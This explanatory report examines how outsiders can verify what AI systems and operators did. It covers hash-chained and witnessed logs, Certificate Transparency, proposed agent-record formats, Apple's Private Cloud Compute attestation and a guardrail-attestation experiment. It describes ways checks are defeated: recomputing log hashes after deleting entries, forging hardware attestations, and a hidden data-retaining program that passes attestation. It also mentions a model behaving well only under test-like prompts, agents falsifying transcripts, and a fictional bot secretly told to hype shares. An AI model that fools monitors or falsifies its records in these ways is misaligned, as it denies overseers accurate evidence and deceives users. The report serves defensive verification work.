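Suppose the lender from the opening example keeps a hash-chained log, in which each hash includes the one before. The log has three refusals, and nobody reviewed the one in the middle:

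```
h1 = hash(entry 1: refuse 1187, approved)
h2 = hash(entry 2: refuse 1188, no approval + h1)
h3 = hash(entry 3: refuse 1189, approved + h2)
```

Deleting entry 2 alone would break the chain. But the lender has the whole chain and the hashing method is public, so the lender can also calculate a new final hash from entry 3 and h1.

| | Original log | Log after deletion and recalculation |
|---|---|---|
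| Refusals listed | 1187, 1188, 1189 | 1187, 1189 |
| Final hash | hash(entry 3 + h2) | hash(entry 3 + h1) |
| Result of checking the links | Passes | Passes |

A regulator who receives only the shorter log has no reason to doubt it. A laptop could recompute the hashes for a million entries in seconds, and the lender can sign the new final hash too.

The lender could not do this undetected if someone else already had the original result. If an outside witness had received the number of entries, 3, and the final hash, h3, on the evening of 31 March, a log with two entries and a different final hash would expose the deletion. The witness needs to keep only those two values and learns nothing about the applicants.

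The protection starts only when the witness receives its copy. If the lender sends a copy once a day, it can still rewrite that day's entries before sending the copy. A refusal that the lender never logged would be missing from both versions.

### Certificate Transparency

The DigiNotar break-in motivated the design of Certificate Transparency, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, is one of several organisations that run the system's public logs of website certificates. The logs let a website's owner discover a false certificate, but they do not stop an authority from issuing one.

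A simple chain would be too slow, because a checker might have to recalculate hundreds of thousands of hashes to confirm that one certificate is in a chain of a million. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach considered a log whose operator nobody trusts. Auditors challenge the operator to prove that particular entries are still present and that the log is consistent with its earlier contents. Crosby and Wallach proposed a tree of hashes to keep these proofs short. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an experimental specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling from 2021, uses essentially the same tree.

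Computer scientists call this structure a Merkle tree. The one below contains eight certificates. Each number stands for the hash of one certificate, and each letter stands for the hash of the two values beneath it.

```
              root
           /        \
         k            l
       /   \        /   \
      g     h      i     j
     / \   / \    / \   / \
    1   2 3   4  5   6 7   8
```

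Changing any certificate changes every hash above it, including the root. The log's operator signs the root, the number of entries and the time, and publishes the result as a signed tree head.

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the tree. For certificate 3, the log supplies hashes 4, g and l. The checker, who already has the certificate, calculates its hash and combines it with 4 to get h, then h with g to get k, and k with l to get a root. If this matches the signed root, the certificate is in the log, because no known computer could find false values that produce the same root. Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries it can cover, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

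A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose a checker saved the tree head when the log had four certificates, so the saved root was k, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies l, and the checker combines it with the saved k. If the result matches the new root, the first four certificates are still there, unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had altered certificate 2, the left half of the tree would no longer produce k. For other sizes the proof needs a few more hashes, but never more than 21 for a million entries.

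The checker must have kept the old tree head. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, a guide from a project that publishes software for such logs, warns that without old tree heads an operator could recalculate the whole tree around an altered record, and an auditor could not detect it. A Merkle tree has the same weakness as the three-entry chain, and the same remedy.

A website's certificate goes through the following steps:

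1. The certificate authority sends a draft of the certificate to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the finished certificate.
4. The logs add the certificate to their trees and publish new tree heads.
5. When someone visits the website, the browser checks the timestamps. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it has timestamps from at least two logs.
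6. Monitors, which are programs run by website owners or others, download new entries and look for names they know.

A timestamp is weaker evidence than an inclusion proof, because a log's operator could issue one and then fail to add the certificate to the log. Laurie and colleagues accept this weakness so that browsing does not have to wait for a proof. Anyone with a timestamp can request the inclusion proof later, and if the log cannot provide it, the signed timestamp is evidence that the operator broke its promise to add the certificate.

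A dishonest log could also show different trees to different people. For example, it could show Iranian users a tree with the false Google certificate and show Google a tree without it. Each tree would be valid, so every proof would pass. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and say users must treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms solve the problem.

People could expose the deception by comparing tree heads, since two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed with the log's key, would prove it. A witness can do this routinely by signing a tree head only after checking that it is consistent with the last one it signed, so an honest witness will not sign two conflicting versions of the log. If browsers required signatures from several independent witnesses, a log would need the help of most of them to show two versions. The rule that a certificate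 needs timestamps from two logs already makes the deception harder, because two operators would have to take part.

If browsers had required timestamps in 2011, they would have rejected the false Google certificate unless the intruder at DigiNotar had logged it. A monitor at Google could have found the entry in July, because Google knew it had not asked DigiNotar for a certificate. Instead, seven weeks passed between the first false Google certificate and the forum post. Even with logging, the attackers could have intercepted some traffic before Google reacted.

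### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

A false certificate can stay in a public log for a long time without the owner of the address noticing, as Cloudflare discovered in September 2025. Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued twelve certificates for the address 1.1.1.1 between February 2024 and August 2025 without asking Cloudflare. Cloudflare offers a free service at that address that looks up the addresses of websites, and devices that use it over an encrypted connection check for a certificate containing 1.1.1.1.

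Fina told Cloudflare that it had made the certificates for internal testing and entered the wrong address by mistake. They look like tests, since they named a fictional company called TEST and included unregistered website names. Fina revoked some within minutes, but others remained valid for weeks, and three were still valid in September. Fina had submitted the certificates to the public logs, where anyone could have found them.

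Cloudflare had better tools for this than almost any other company. It operates logs itself and runs a monitoring service that warns customers about unexpected certificates. But Cloudflare admits three failures. Its system did not send alerts for certificates with IP addresses. Too many certificates were issued for its own names for staff to review by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. The alerts were also so noisy that it had not turned them on for all its domains.

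Outsiders found the certificates first. Someone posted about them on the forum Hacker News on 1 September, and two people then reported them through Cloudflare's channel for security problems, but staff misjudged both reports. On 3 September, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), a message to a public mailing list about certificates, listed three of them with links to the log entries. Cloudflare replied within about half an hour and declared an incident soon afterwards. By that evening, Microsoft was blocking the certificates it knew of, and by the next morning Fina had revoked all of them.

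The danger was smaller than it first appeared. To impersonate the service, an attacker would have needed one of the private keys, a way to intercept the traffic, and a victim whose device trusted Fina. Microsoft's software trusted Fina, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's software did not by default. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Fina said that the keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare noted that it could not verify this. The log showed that the certificates existed, but it did not record what Fina had done with the keys.

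Once people started looking, they found more such certificates, which had also been public. Replies to Zhang listed a Fina certificate for 2.2.2.2, which belongs to Oracle, and certificates for private network addresses and for names with spaces in them.

transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes between checking that a log's operator behaves correctly and checking that the entries themselves are harmless. It warns that people who have done some of the checks easily come to believe that they have verified the log. Standard software can do the first job for any log. The second needs someone who knows what the log should contain, and for 1.1.1.1 only Cloudflare knew for certain which certificates it had requested. Zhang could only infer that Fina's were false because a test company was very unlikely to control Cloudflare's address.

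### Formats for the records of AI agents

Several people have adapted these methods to AI agents. Two proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft does not carry the task force's approval.

Stone (2026), in *AIVS*, proposes a file that an operator could email to a customer. It contains a hash-chained log of one agent session, an optional signature and a small program that checks the chain. Stone says the file lets anyone verify that every action in the session is accounted for. Stone later concedes in the same draft that an agent that controls its own logging can construct a false chain from the start, which contradicts that claim.

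Each hash in this draft's chain includes the name of the tool, the time, the cost and a few identifying numbers, but not the tool's inputs or outputs. Stone left them out so that operators can shorten or redact them without breaking the chain. If the lender's agent sent a refusal letter, the chain would fix the time and the fact that it used the letter tool, but someone could later replace the applicant's name, and both the chain and the signature would still pass. Hashing the redacted version of each input would have avoided this. The checking program also comes from the party under suspicion, so a careful customer should use a separately downloaded copy.

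*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for an agent's messages, tool calls and written reasoning. The operator signs the whole record, including the inputs and outputs, and can submit it to an outside transparency service, a public log like those used for certificates. A record submitted this way is a sounder basis for verification than a file the operator keeps. This version of the draft expired in August 2026.

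Halo-record is a free Python package by Brian Kuan. It writes a line for each tool call, model call or approval, and each line includes the hash of the previous one. It stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of raw values, and anyone can check the chain without a key. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* explains that an operator could delete a day of embarrassing records and seal the chain again. To counter this, a witness can periodically store the number of records and the latest hash. Kuan told Help Net Security that most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

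Kuan plans to fund the work with a paid witness service, so he gains if people accept that they need one. Stone works for SwarmSync.AI, which distributes the checking software for the AIVS format, and benefits if others adopt it. Kuan's argument for a witness still holds, since anyone can repeat the three-entry calculation. Help Net Security adds that a witness run by the operator proves nothing to a customer. A customer should also question the independence of a hosted service paid by the operators it watches. The customer could reduce the risk of relying on such a service by keeping its own copy of the latest hash, which takes almost no effort.

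*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) defines three levels of assurance based on these differences. At the lowest level, a record is consistent with its own hashes, but an attacker could have invented the whole chain. At the next, a signature with a key the verifier already accepts shows who produced the record. At the highest, an independent witness has also signed the latest hash, so the operator cannot cut the chain off before that point. A different key does not make a witness independent, because one company can own many keys. The verifier must have its own reasons for regarding the witness as separate.

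Abak also requires separate records for a decision, the resulting instruction, the attempt to carry it out and the observed effect. For the lender, these might be the decision to refuse an application, the order to print the letter, the printing, and the letter's arrival. Separate records prevent the lender from presenting evidence of one step as evidence of another. For example, a log entry that an underwriter blocked a refusal does not show that the printer stopped. But Abak states that the holder of a valid key can sign a false report at any of the three levels.

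### What the logging costs

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measures a working prototype called RuntimeGuard-AI V2, which checks a request against a rule, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. Beshane had published an earlier version with performance claims that the released software did not reproduce, and the new paper replaces them with reproducible measurements.

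The main design choice is when to return the receipt. If the program answers before the record is safely on disk, a crash in between erases the record of an action that has already gone ahead. If it waits for the disk, every request takes longer. RuntimeGuard-AI lets the operator choose, and the receipt states whether the program had waited. On one computer with four parallel workers and prompts of 2,048 bytes, Beshane measured the following:

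| | Middle value of delay per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Rule check only | 0.001 milliseconds | about 1,718,000 |
| Signed record, without waiting for the disk | 0.14 milliseconds | about 27,200 |
| Signed record, after waiting for the disk | 16 milliseconds | about 240 |

Waiting for the disk made the system more than a hundred times slower, and extra workers did not help because the program writes records one at a time to keep them in order. Even so, 240 requests per second is about 20 million a day, far more than any lender needs. A delay of 16 milliseconds would be negligible for an agent that takes several seconds to choose each action. A company with hundreds of millions of users would need many such machines, each with its own sequence of records, so a verifier would need to know how many sequences exist.

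The cryptography that outsiders rely on took little computing time. The program groups records into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each and signs the root together with the hash of the previous batch's statement. Sealing 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds and checking that one record was in a batch took about four millionths of a second, so computing time is a poor reason not to give fingerprints to an outsider.

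Beshane tested only one simple rule on a single machine and acknowledges that, without an outside witness, an operator could keep two versions of the history, restore an older valid copy of the whole log, or suppress records before sealing a batch. The signed receipts help with some of this. If the lender sent each applicant a receipt with the refusal letter, the applicant could later demand the matching record, and the lender could not easily explain its absence. However, an operator that planned to hide a decision would not send a receipt for it.

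### Who could reject an unlogged action

In response to the OpenAI incident, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes storing fingerprints of important agent records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many parties maintain. Other outside logs would serve the same purpose. The paper reports no tests of its design.

At OpenAI, such fingerprints would have resolved some of the researchers' doubts. If an outsider had received a hash of the message board every hour, the researchers could have checked whether anyone had altered it between each hourly copy and 20 July. The fingerprints would not have exposed transcripts that agents falsified at the time of writing, and OpenAI would have had to choose to send the fingerprints before it knew it would need them.

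Certificate authorities don't have that choice in practice, because browsers reject certificates that lack timestamps, and a certificate that browsers reject is of little use. Browsers can check timestamps quickly and do so for every certificate, so they don't need to know which ones are suspicious. A handful of companies make almost all browsers, so authorities can't ignore their requirement. This requirement makes the logs nearly complete, which hashes alone could not do. Most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 don't require timestamps, so they lack this assurance. Cloudflare called its discovery "a lucky one" because Fina had logged the certificates anyway.

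For AI actions, the closest equivalent to the browser is the service that receives the request. Railway could reject any command to delete a database unless it came with a timestamp from an outside log. It would not need to know whether a person or an agent had sent the command, since the rule would apply to both. But Railway competes with other hosting companies, and customers might prefer one without this requirement. A failure at the log would also block legitimate deletions. No small group of companies has the power over cloud services that browser makers have over certificates, so such a rule would probably need an industry agreement or a law.

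A law could also let the person affected enforce logging, by providing that a loan refusal has no legal effect unless the letter includes a timestamp from an approved log. The applicant or a court would then check for the timestamp and reject a refusal without one, as browsers do with certificates. This would give the lender a strong reason to log every refusal.

Such a log could not be as open as certificate logs. Certificates contain little that is secret, but a loan refusal is private, so the log would have to contain only fingerprints. A stranger like Zhang could not browse it and notice something odd, but the regulator could pick entries at random and order the lender to produce the matching records, and each applicant could check their own. Cloudflare overlooked readable entries about its own address for eighteen months, so a log of unreadable entries would need people with a clear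 duty to check it.

Many actions never reach an outside party that could reject them. Copilot's unlogged file readings took place entirely on Microsoft's servers, so customers had no chance to demand a timestamp first. A user's device can, however, examine a server before sending it anything. Apple's iPhones do this for certain AI requests, which they send only to servers whose software appears in a public log.

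## Remote attestation: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Like the lender's regulator, an iPhone user who sends an AI request to Apple's servers has to decide whether to trust a machine they cannot inspect. Apple uses remote attestation, in which the phone checks a statement signed by the server's hardware before it sends anything. This bears on whether the published program was the one that ran, which Cedar's proofs did not establish.

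### How attestation works

Suppose the lender publishes its rules engine with the March rules built in, and the regulator wants to know that the lender's server is running that version. Asking the server is useless, since an altered program could return whatever hash the lender wanted. The hashing has to happen in hardware, before the program starts:

1. The chip maker puts a secret signing key into each processor and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
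2. When the server starts, the processor hashes each piece of software before running it. It keeps the result, called the measurement, in a register that the software cannot overwrite.
3. The regulator sends the server a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The processor signs the measurement together with that number, so the lender cannot replay an attestation it recorded last month.
5. The regulator checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, hashes the published program on its own computer and compares the two hashes.

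Software loads in stages, and on many machines the register combines them much as a hash chain does:

```
new value = hash(old value + hash of the next component)
```

Replacing any component, or loading two components in a different order, changes the final value. In Apple's devices, a separate security processor called the Secure Enclave produces the attestation. According to Apple's support pages, the attestation includes firmware hashes that the device computed during startup and stored in hardware registers.

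The program usually runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that isolates it from the rest of the machine and its administrators. The signed statement can also contain a public key whose matching private key exists only inside that area, so only the measured program can decrypt what the regulator encrypts with the public key. Without that step, the lender could answer the regulator's questions from a server running the measured program and do the real work on a different one.

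The measurement covers only what the hardware hashed. If the engine loads its rules from a database after it starts, the attestation identifies the engine but not the rules, so the lender could still relax a rule for a weekend. For the attestation to cover the rules, the lender would have to build them into the measured program or make that program accept only a rule file with a particular hash.

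Even a complete measurement requires some trust. *Sealed Computation* (2019), a paper on requirements for trustworthy cloud computing, distinguishes evidence a verifier can check directly, such as a signature, from the mechanism that produced it, which the verifier has to trust.

### What Apple promises

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices to see which requests those are. On the version they tested, proofreading a text stayed on the device, while summarising a text or an email went to Apple's servers. The device makes this choice in the background, and the researchers found no setting that keeps everything local.

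Apple cannot encrypt these requests all the way, as it does with iMessage, because the model has to read a request to answer it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the announcement by the company's security engineers, therefore sets five requirements for the servers:

- They use a request only to answer it and keep nothing afterwards.
- Technical limits enforce the privacy promises, so that they do not depend on staff following a policy.
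- Apple's engineers have no privileged way in, even during an outage.
- An attacker cannot go after one person's requests without attacking the system broadly.
- Outside researchers can check the promises, and can check that the software they examined is the software in use.

To meet these requirements, Apple left out tools administrators normally rely on, including remote command lines and general-purpose logging. The only logs and metrics that can leave a server are those Apple specified in advance. The Secure Enclave creates a new encryption key for the data disk at every restart and does not save it, so anything left on the disk is unreadable after a restart.

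Unlike the lender, which offers a log to show what its system did, Apple promises to keep almost no log, because a log of requests would be another copy of the users' data. An auditor could therefore learn almost nothing from logs about what a server did with a particular email last March, so the evidence has to come from the software itself, before the request is sent.

### How a phone refuses a server

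Apple records measurements of all the code in each release of its server software in a public, append-only log, similar to the logs of website certificates. When someone asks for a summary of an email, the phone obtains a list of available servers. It checks each server's certificate and attestation, and looks for a release in the log that matches the attested measurement. It then encrypts the request so that only the matching servers can open it, which prevents a server with altered or unlisted software from reading the email.

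The affected party's own phone enforces the rule here, as a browser does with certificates. The phone also decides who can decrypt the data, which largely settles whether every request went through the approved software. A loan applicant has no such control, because the lender already holds the application.

Apple can still run software with unwelcome features, but phones will accept it only if Apple lists it in the log. If an engineer added a routine that saves prompts, the measurement of the modified software would have to go into the log, where Apple could not remove it undetected. Apple has also committed to publishing the software within 90 days or when the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. A release could therefore handle requests for weeks before any outsider could read it. Apple could not later publish a version without the routine in its place, because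 the hash would not match.

Apple also tries to prevent its servers from identifying who sent a request. An outside company relays the traffic and hides the phone's network address. Each request carries a credential that Apple signed without seeing its contents, so Apple can check that the credential is valid but can't tell who received it.

### What outside researchers found

According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone with a suitable Mac can download the releases, check that the log is consistent, and run the server software in a virtual machine. They can also modify the software and observe the results. The virtual version starts up slightly differently and runs demonstration models. Apple has published source code for some components, including the one that builds and checks attestations, and pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

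Dittmar and colleagues examined the user's device, because Apple also wrote its software and an iPhone that skipped the attestation check would look no different to its owner. They watched the messages between programs on a Mac as it summarised a note, and confirmed the result on a research iPhone. The devices followed the published protocol, including running the program that validates the server's attestation.

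One type of credential should work only once, but the researchers could use the same one between two and five times. Servers accepted credentials copied from another Mac, although Apple's documentation said that servers check whether the two types they receive belong together. Servers also accepted a longer-lived credential after the researchers overwrote its signature with zeros.

None of this exposed anyone's email, and an abuser would still have needed one valid credential. The missing signature check is the most instructive finding for verification because Apple's published source code contains that check. Someone who had only read the code would have been wrong about the live service. Outsiders also cannot compile the source code into the exact file that runs on the servers. The log therefore identifies the compiled program, and anyone who wants to know what it does has to read machine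 code without the programmers' names for its parts. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, found a worse flaw. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that he could write files with the system's highest privileges and divert data connected with AI requests to his own machine. Apple fixed the flaw and paid him $150,000, the maximum on its published scale for an attack on request data from a privileged position in the network. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, lists all releases before the fix as affected and briefly describes the flaw as one that might have let an attacker in a privileged network position leak sensitive information. Apple did at least request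 a catalogue number for a flaw that users could do nothing about, which Microsoft had refused to do for Copilot.

### Google's data centres and rival designs

In June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run the system on Google's servers, which combine Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's own Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple still approves all the software, and its devices reject anything else. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system. For components that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent makers. Google Cloud says the two companies developed the underlying host software together as open source.

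Apple said these servers would gain the full set of protections gradually, over a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple was keeping its own servers running alongside Google's and planned to update its security guide later in the year. In September Apple also gave the system the job of processing photographs for Apple Reference Image, a feature meant to prove that a picture came from a genuine iPhone camera.

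Google has a similar service for its Gemini models, Private AI Compute. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) describes a public record of its server software, an independent audit, and a check that the user's device makes before sending anything. Until now the service has erased everything after each task, but Google plans to let it remember information between sessions, with the keys held on users' devices. A promise to erase data is easier to examine than a promise about who can open a permanent store.

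In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs described a design for confidential inference. User data would stay encrypted except inside protected environments running approved code, and the same protection would make the model harder to steal. This was a design study, not a service that customers could test. It focused on controls within the operator's systems, whereas Apple's most unusual step was to let outsiders download the software its servers run.

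### Who must still be trusted

Apple fills several roles that are separate in the lender example. It operates the service, designs the chips in its own data centres, certifies their keys and writes the software that phones use to check them. According to *PCC* (2024), a review by the security consultancy Trail of Bits from the month of the announcement, attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. If Apple certified a key that did not belong to a genuine server, it could use that key to sign a statement containing any measurement in the log, and phones would accept the statement.

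The design therefore protects users well against a rogue engineer or an intruder, who would have to get past hardware and procedures that other people control. It protects them less against a decision by Apple itself. A secret programme would need the cooperation of people in several teams and would ruin a product that Apple sells on privacy. These are good reasons to believe Apple, but they don't come from cryptography.

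Outside auditors cover part of this gap. Apple images the components of each server before sealing it, several teams cross-check the records before the server's keys receive a certificate, and an outside observer monitors the process. An independent auditor also reports every quarter on how Apple sets up and protects the servers, the stage when someone could introduce a false key. Apple says the auditor gives no assurance about its AI services.

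Apple does not make the chips in Google's data centres, so it could not forge their attestations as easily, but users must now also rely on Intel, NVIDIA and Google. If one of the two required attestations comes from Google's Titan chip, the arrangement protects users better against a thief or a technician than against Google, which makes that chip and runs the building.

The lender could offer its regulator stronger evidence on this point than Apple offers its users. If it ran its rules engine on an Intel or AMD processor, the signing key would belong to a chip maker with no stake in the lender's loans.

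### Forged attestations

That separation helps only if the lender cannot bypass the protection in its own processor. In autumn 2025, three academic teams showed that people with physical access to a server could bypass this kind of protection.

| Attack | Team | Products affected | What the team showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and University of Birmingham | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | A tampered system could pass AMD's attestation |
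| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | Intel SGX | An attacker could forge Intel attestations |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Forged attestations passed Intel's own checks and could make NVIDIA's protection for AI workloads appear to be active |

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP are the makers' names for their trusted execution environments. TEE.fail was the most worrying of the three attacks because it worked on a newer generation of servers with up-to-date software, using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

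Intel and AMD replied that these products do not promise to resist attacks by someone with physical access. AMD said it did not plan a fix. NVIDIA pointed to physical security as an additional safeguard. The Battering RAM paper argued that a real defence would require redesigning the hardware, so a software update would not solve the problem.

Makers can usually repair other flaws in these products. An April 2026 entry in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describes a fault in AMD's firmware that could have let someone in control of a machine's underlying software compromise the protected area. Google had already dealt with it, and customers did not need to do anything. A February entry covers a set of flaws in Intel's TDX firmware.

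The chip makers' position is reasonable for their intended customer, a company that rents servers in a guarded building and worries about other tenants or a dishonest administrator. It is much less reassuring to a regulator, because the lender owns its servers, keeps them in its own rooms and can work on them for as long as it likes. The chip makers' promise does not cover tampering by the lender, which is what the regulator needs to guard against.

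The lender could address this by renting its servers from a large cloud company, which would have little reason to help it deceive a regulator. The attestation would then have to show where the machine is as well as what it runs, since the lender could otherwise forge a statement on a server of its own. Apple's ledger of Google machines serves this purpose. A key taken from a second-hand server should be useless if the ledger does not list that server.

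Apple planned for physical attacks on its servers. It assumes a skilled attacker might defeat one machine, so it spreads requests across machines so that the attacker could read only a small share and could not choose whose requests to read. The three teams tested Intel and AMD processors, not Apple's.

### The same program on the road

Even if the hardware is sound and the keys are safe, so that the verifier knows exactly which program ran, that knowledge can be of very little use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars show.

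Before a manufacturer can sell a car in the United States, it has to show that the car meets limits on pollutants, including nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's diesels passed a laboratory test that measured their exhaust while they ran on rollers, following a fixed schedule of speeds.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on the road, hoping to show European regulators how clean American diesels were. The engineers loaded portable instruments into three cars and drove them around California, taking one nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had met the standard when tested on rollers at a California state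 laboratory.

The group published the results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but when California's regulators tested them again, emissions had improved only a little. The regulators then threatened to withhold approval of the 2016 models, and in September 2015 the company admitted what it had done.

On 18 September the Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015. The engine software used steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect a laboratory test. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and otherwise switched to settings under which the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

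Volkswagen's cars ran the same program in the laboratory and on the road. If every car had contained an attestation chip, regulators could have confirmed that each ran the certified software, but the cars would still have polluted because the deceit was in that software.

The engineers caught it without reading any code, by measuring the exhaust in conditions that the software did not recognise as a test. Other researchers later found the test-detecting code by analysing the firmware. Because Apple publishes its server software, outsiders can analyse that code from the start, though someone still has to do the analysis.

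### Two programs that passed the same checks

*The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) uses a small model of Private Cloud Compute to examine whether a phone could tell an honest server program from one that secretly kept information. The work was prompted by Apple Reference Image, in which Apple's server has to process the raw picture unencrypted to certify a photograph.

Husain and Nguyen wrote two programs and entered the measurements of both in a simulated log. Each program resized a photograph and returned it. The second also performed a single step of training a small neural network on a reduced copy of the photograph and saved part of the result. On 27 photographs, both programs passed the attestation and log checks and returned byte-identical pictures. When the researchers removed the second program from the log, the simulated phone rejected it, so the checks were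 working.

The saved part, about 48 kilobytes, looked like ordinary training data but was equivalent to a copy of the small picture. In the first layer of such a network, training on one picture produces these numbers for an artificial neuron:

```
saved weight values = b × picture
saved bias value    = b
```

Here b is the same number for every pixel, so dividing the weight values by b gives back the picture. The recovered images, 64 by 64 pixels, matched the originals except for rounding errors.

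Husain and Nguyen do not suggest that Apple does this, and they could not test it on Apple's real servers. Their set-up also left out two of Apple's defences. On Apple's servers, the saved file would become unreadable at the next restart, so such a program would also need a way to send it out. Apple would also have to publish the program, and a researcher might notice that it saves the file and sends it out. The experiment does show that the phone's own check cannot distinguish the two programs. The check confirms that Apple has listed the software, but people have to read the software to find out whether it behaves as promised.

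A program is harder to read when it includes an AI model. Volkswagen's switch was code that an analyst could find and explain. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and Husain and Nguyen point out that it can depend on the input in complex ways without any recognisable branch in the code. A model that behaved well only when a prompt resembled a safety test would have the same hash during the test and afterwards. An attested guardrail has the same limit, because the hash identifies the check that ran but not how much it misses.

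Outsiders can check some of Apple's promises by testing the live service, much as road tests check a car's emissions. Apple's servers receive nothing that identifies the sender, so it would be hard to program them to treat an examiner's requests differently. Dittmar and colleagues sent the service thousands of benchmark questions and found that its answers did not depend on earlier requests, as Apple had promised. Retention is harder to test this way. Anyone with the right instruments can measure a car's exhaust, but a server could secretly keep a picture without affecting anything the phone receives.

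## Proving that a guardrail ran: the Proof-of-Guardrail experiment

An iPhone checks Apple's servers automatically, but someone chatting with an AI bot on the messaging app Telegram has no such check. The bot's developer may be one person with a rented server who advertises a guardrail but has switched it off. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an honest developer prove that a particular guardrail checked a particular answer.

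Sahara AI, where several of the researchers work, illustrates the problem on its project page, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, with a fictional investment bot called ALICE Finance Copilot. The bot is advertised as giving fact-checked, unbiased answers, but its developer has disabled the fact-checker and secretly instructed the model to encourage people to buy ALICE shares, exaggerating if necessary. A user who asks about the shares gets a forecast of tenfold returns and cannot tell that it was never fact-checked.

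The developer could publish the whole agent, but many developers treat their instructions to the model as trade secrets. An outside auditor could inspect it, but Jin and colleagues argue that bots operate across many platforms and no single auditor has every user's trust. They therefore wanted a proof that reveals the guardrail and keeps the agent private.

### A public wrapper around a private agent

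The developer puts the guardrail inside a wrapper, an open-source program that all the agent's inputs and outputs pass through. The wrapper runs in an enclave, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) name for its trusted execution environment. AWS's system measures the wrapper as it loads, and the developer then adds the private agent as a secret input. The measurement therefore covers the guardrail and its settings but not the agent's instructions.

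The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and answer messages for its owner. Inside the enclave, the wrapper runs a small server that OpenClaw has to use as its language model. The server forwards each request to the real model, GPT-5.1, and applies the guardrail to the inputs, tool calls and answers.

For each answer, the wrapper calculates a hash:

```
d = hash(question, answer)
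```

It then requests a signed document containing d and the measurement, m. As with Apple's servers, the signature and m show which code was running. Anyone can read the code and see that the guardrail comes before the answer, so a matching d links this answer to a run of the guardrail. Weakening the guardrail changes m, and editing the answer afterwards changes d.

### One message, from question to verified reply

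In the paper's example conversation, a user with $20,000 in savings asks the Telegram bot whether to put all of it into a new cryptocurrency token. The user also asks the bot to attest its answer.

1. OpenClaw receives the message and sends it to the wrapper's server.
2. The server checks the message, gets a reply from GPT-5.1 and checks that too.
3. The agent passes its answer to an attestation tool. The model wrote the text of this tool call, so the guardrail checks it as well.
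4. The wrapper hashes the answer, and AWS's system signs a document containing the hash and the measurements.
5. The bot advises against the investment and adds a short summary of the attestation.
6. The user types a command, and the wrapper returns the full document without passing it through the language model.
7. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with the published code, and hashes the answer to see whether it matches.

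Everything before the last step is worth little as evidence. The bot's summary includes the line "tee_verified: true", which any bot could print.

The demonstration is also weaker than the general design because its hash covers only the answer. If a user asks "Is it safe to put my savings in XYZ?", a developer who controls the chat could ask the agent about an insured bank account instead and return its answer, "Yes, that is safe", with a valid attestation. Including the question in the hash would prevent this.

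In the example, the answer on the user's screen also differs from the attested text. The answer on the screen begins "No. You should not put the entire $20,000", but the attested text begins "No. Do not put the whole". The agent apparently wrote its answer twice. The guardrail should have checked both versions, but the signature covers only the second, so a user can rely only on the text in the document, not the text in the chat.

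In its instructions, Sahara AI tells users to compare the measurement of the application. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, a separate measurement covers the operating system's kernel and start-up code, and another covers the whole package. A careful user would compare the whole-package measurement, because a developer could otherwise alter the operating system without changing the guardrail. The user should also calculate the expected value from the source code, because matching a value supplied by the developer shows only that the developer's program is running.

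### Tampering, delay and cost

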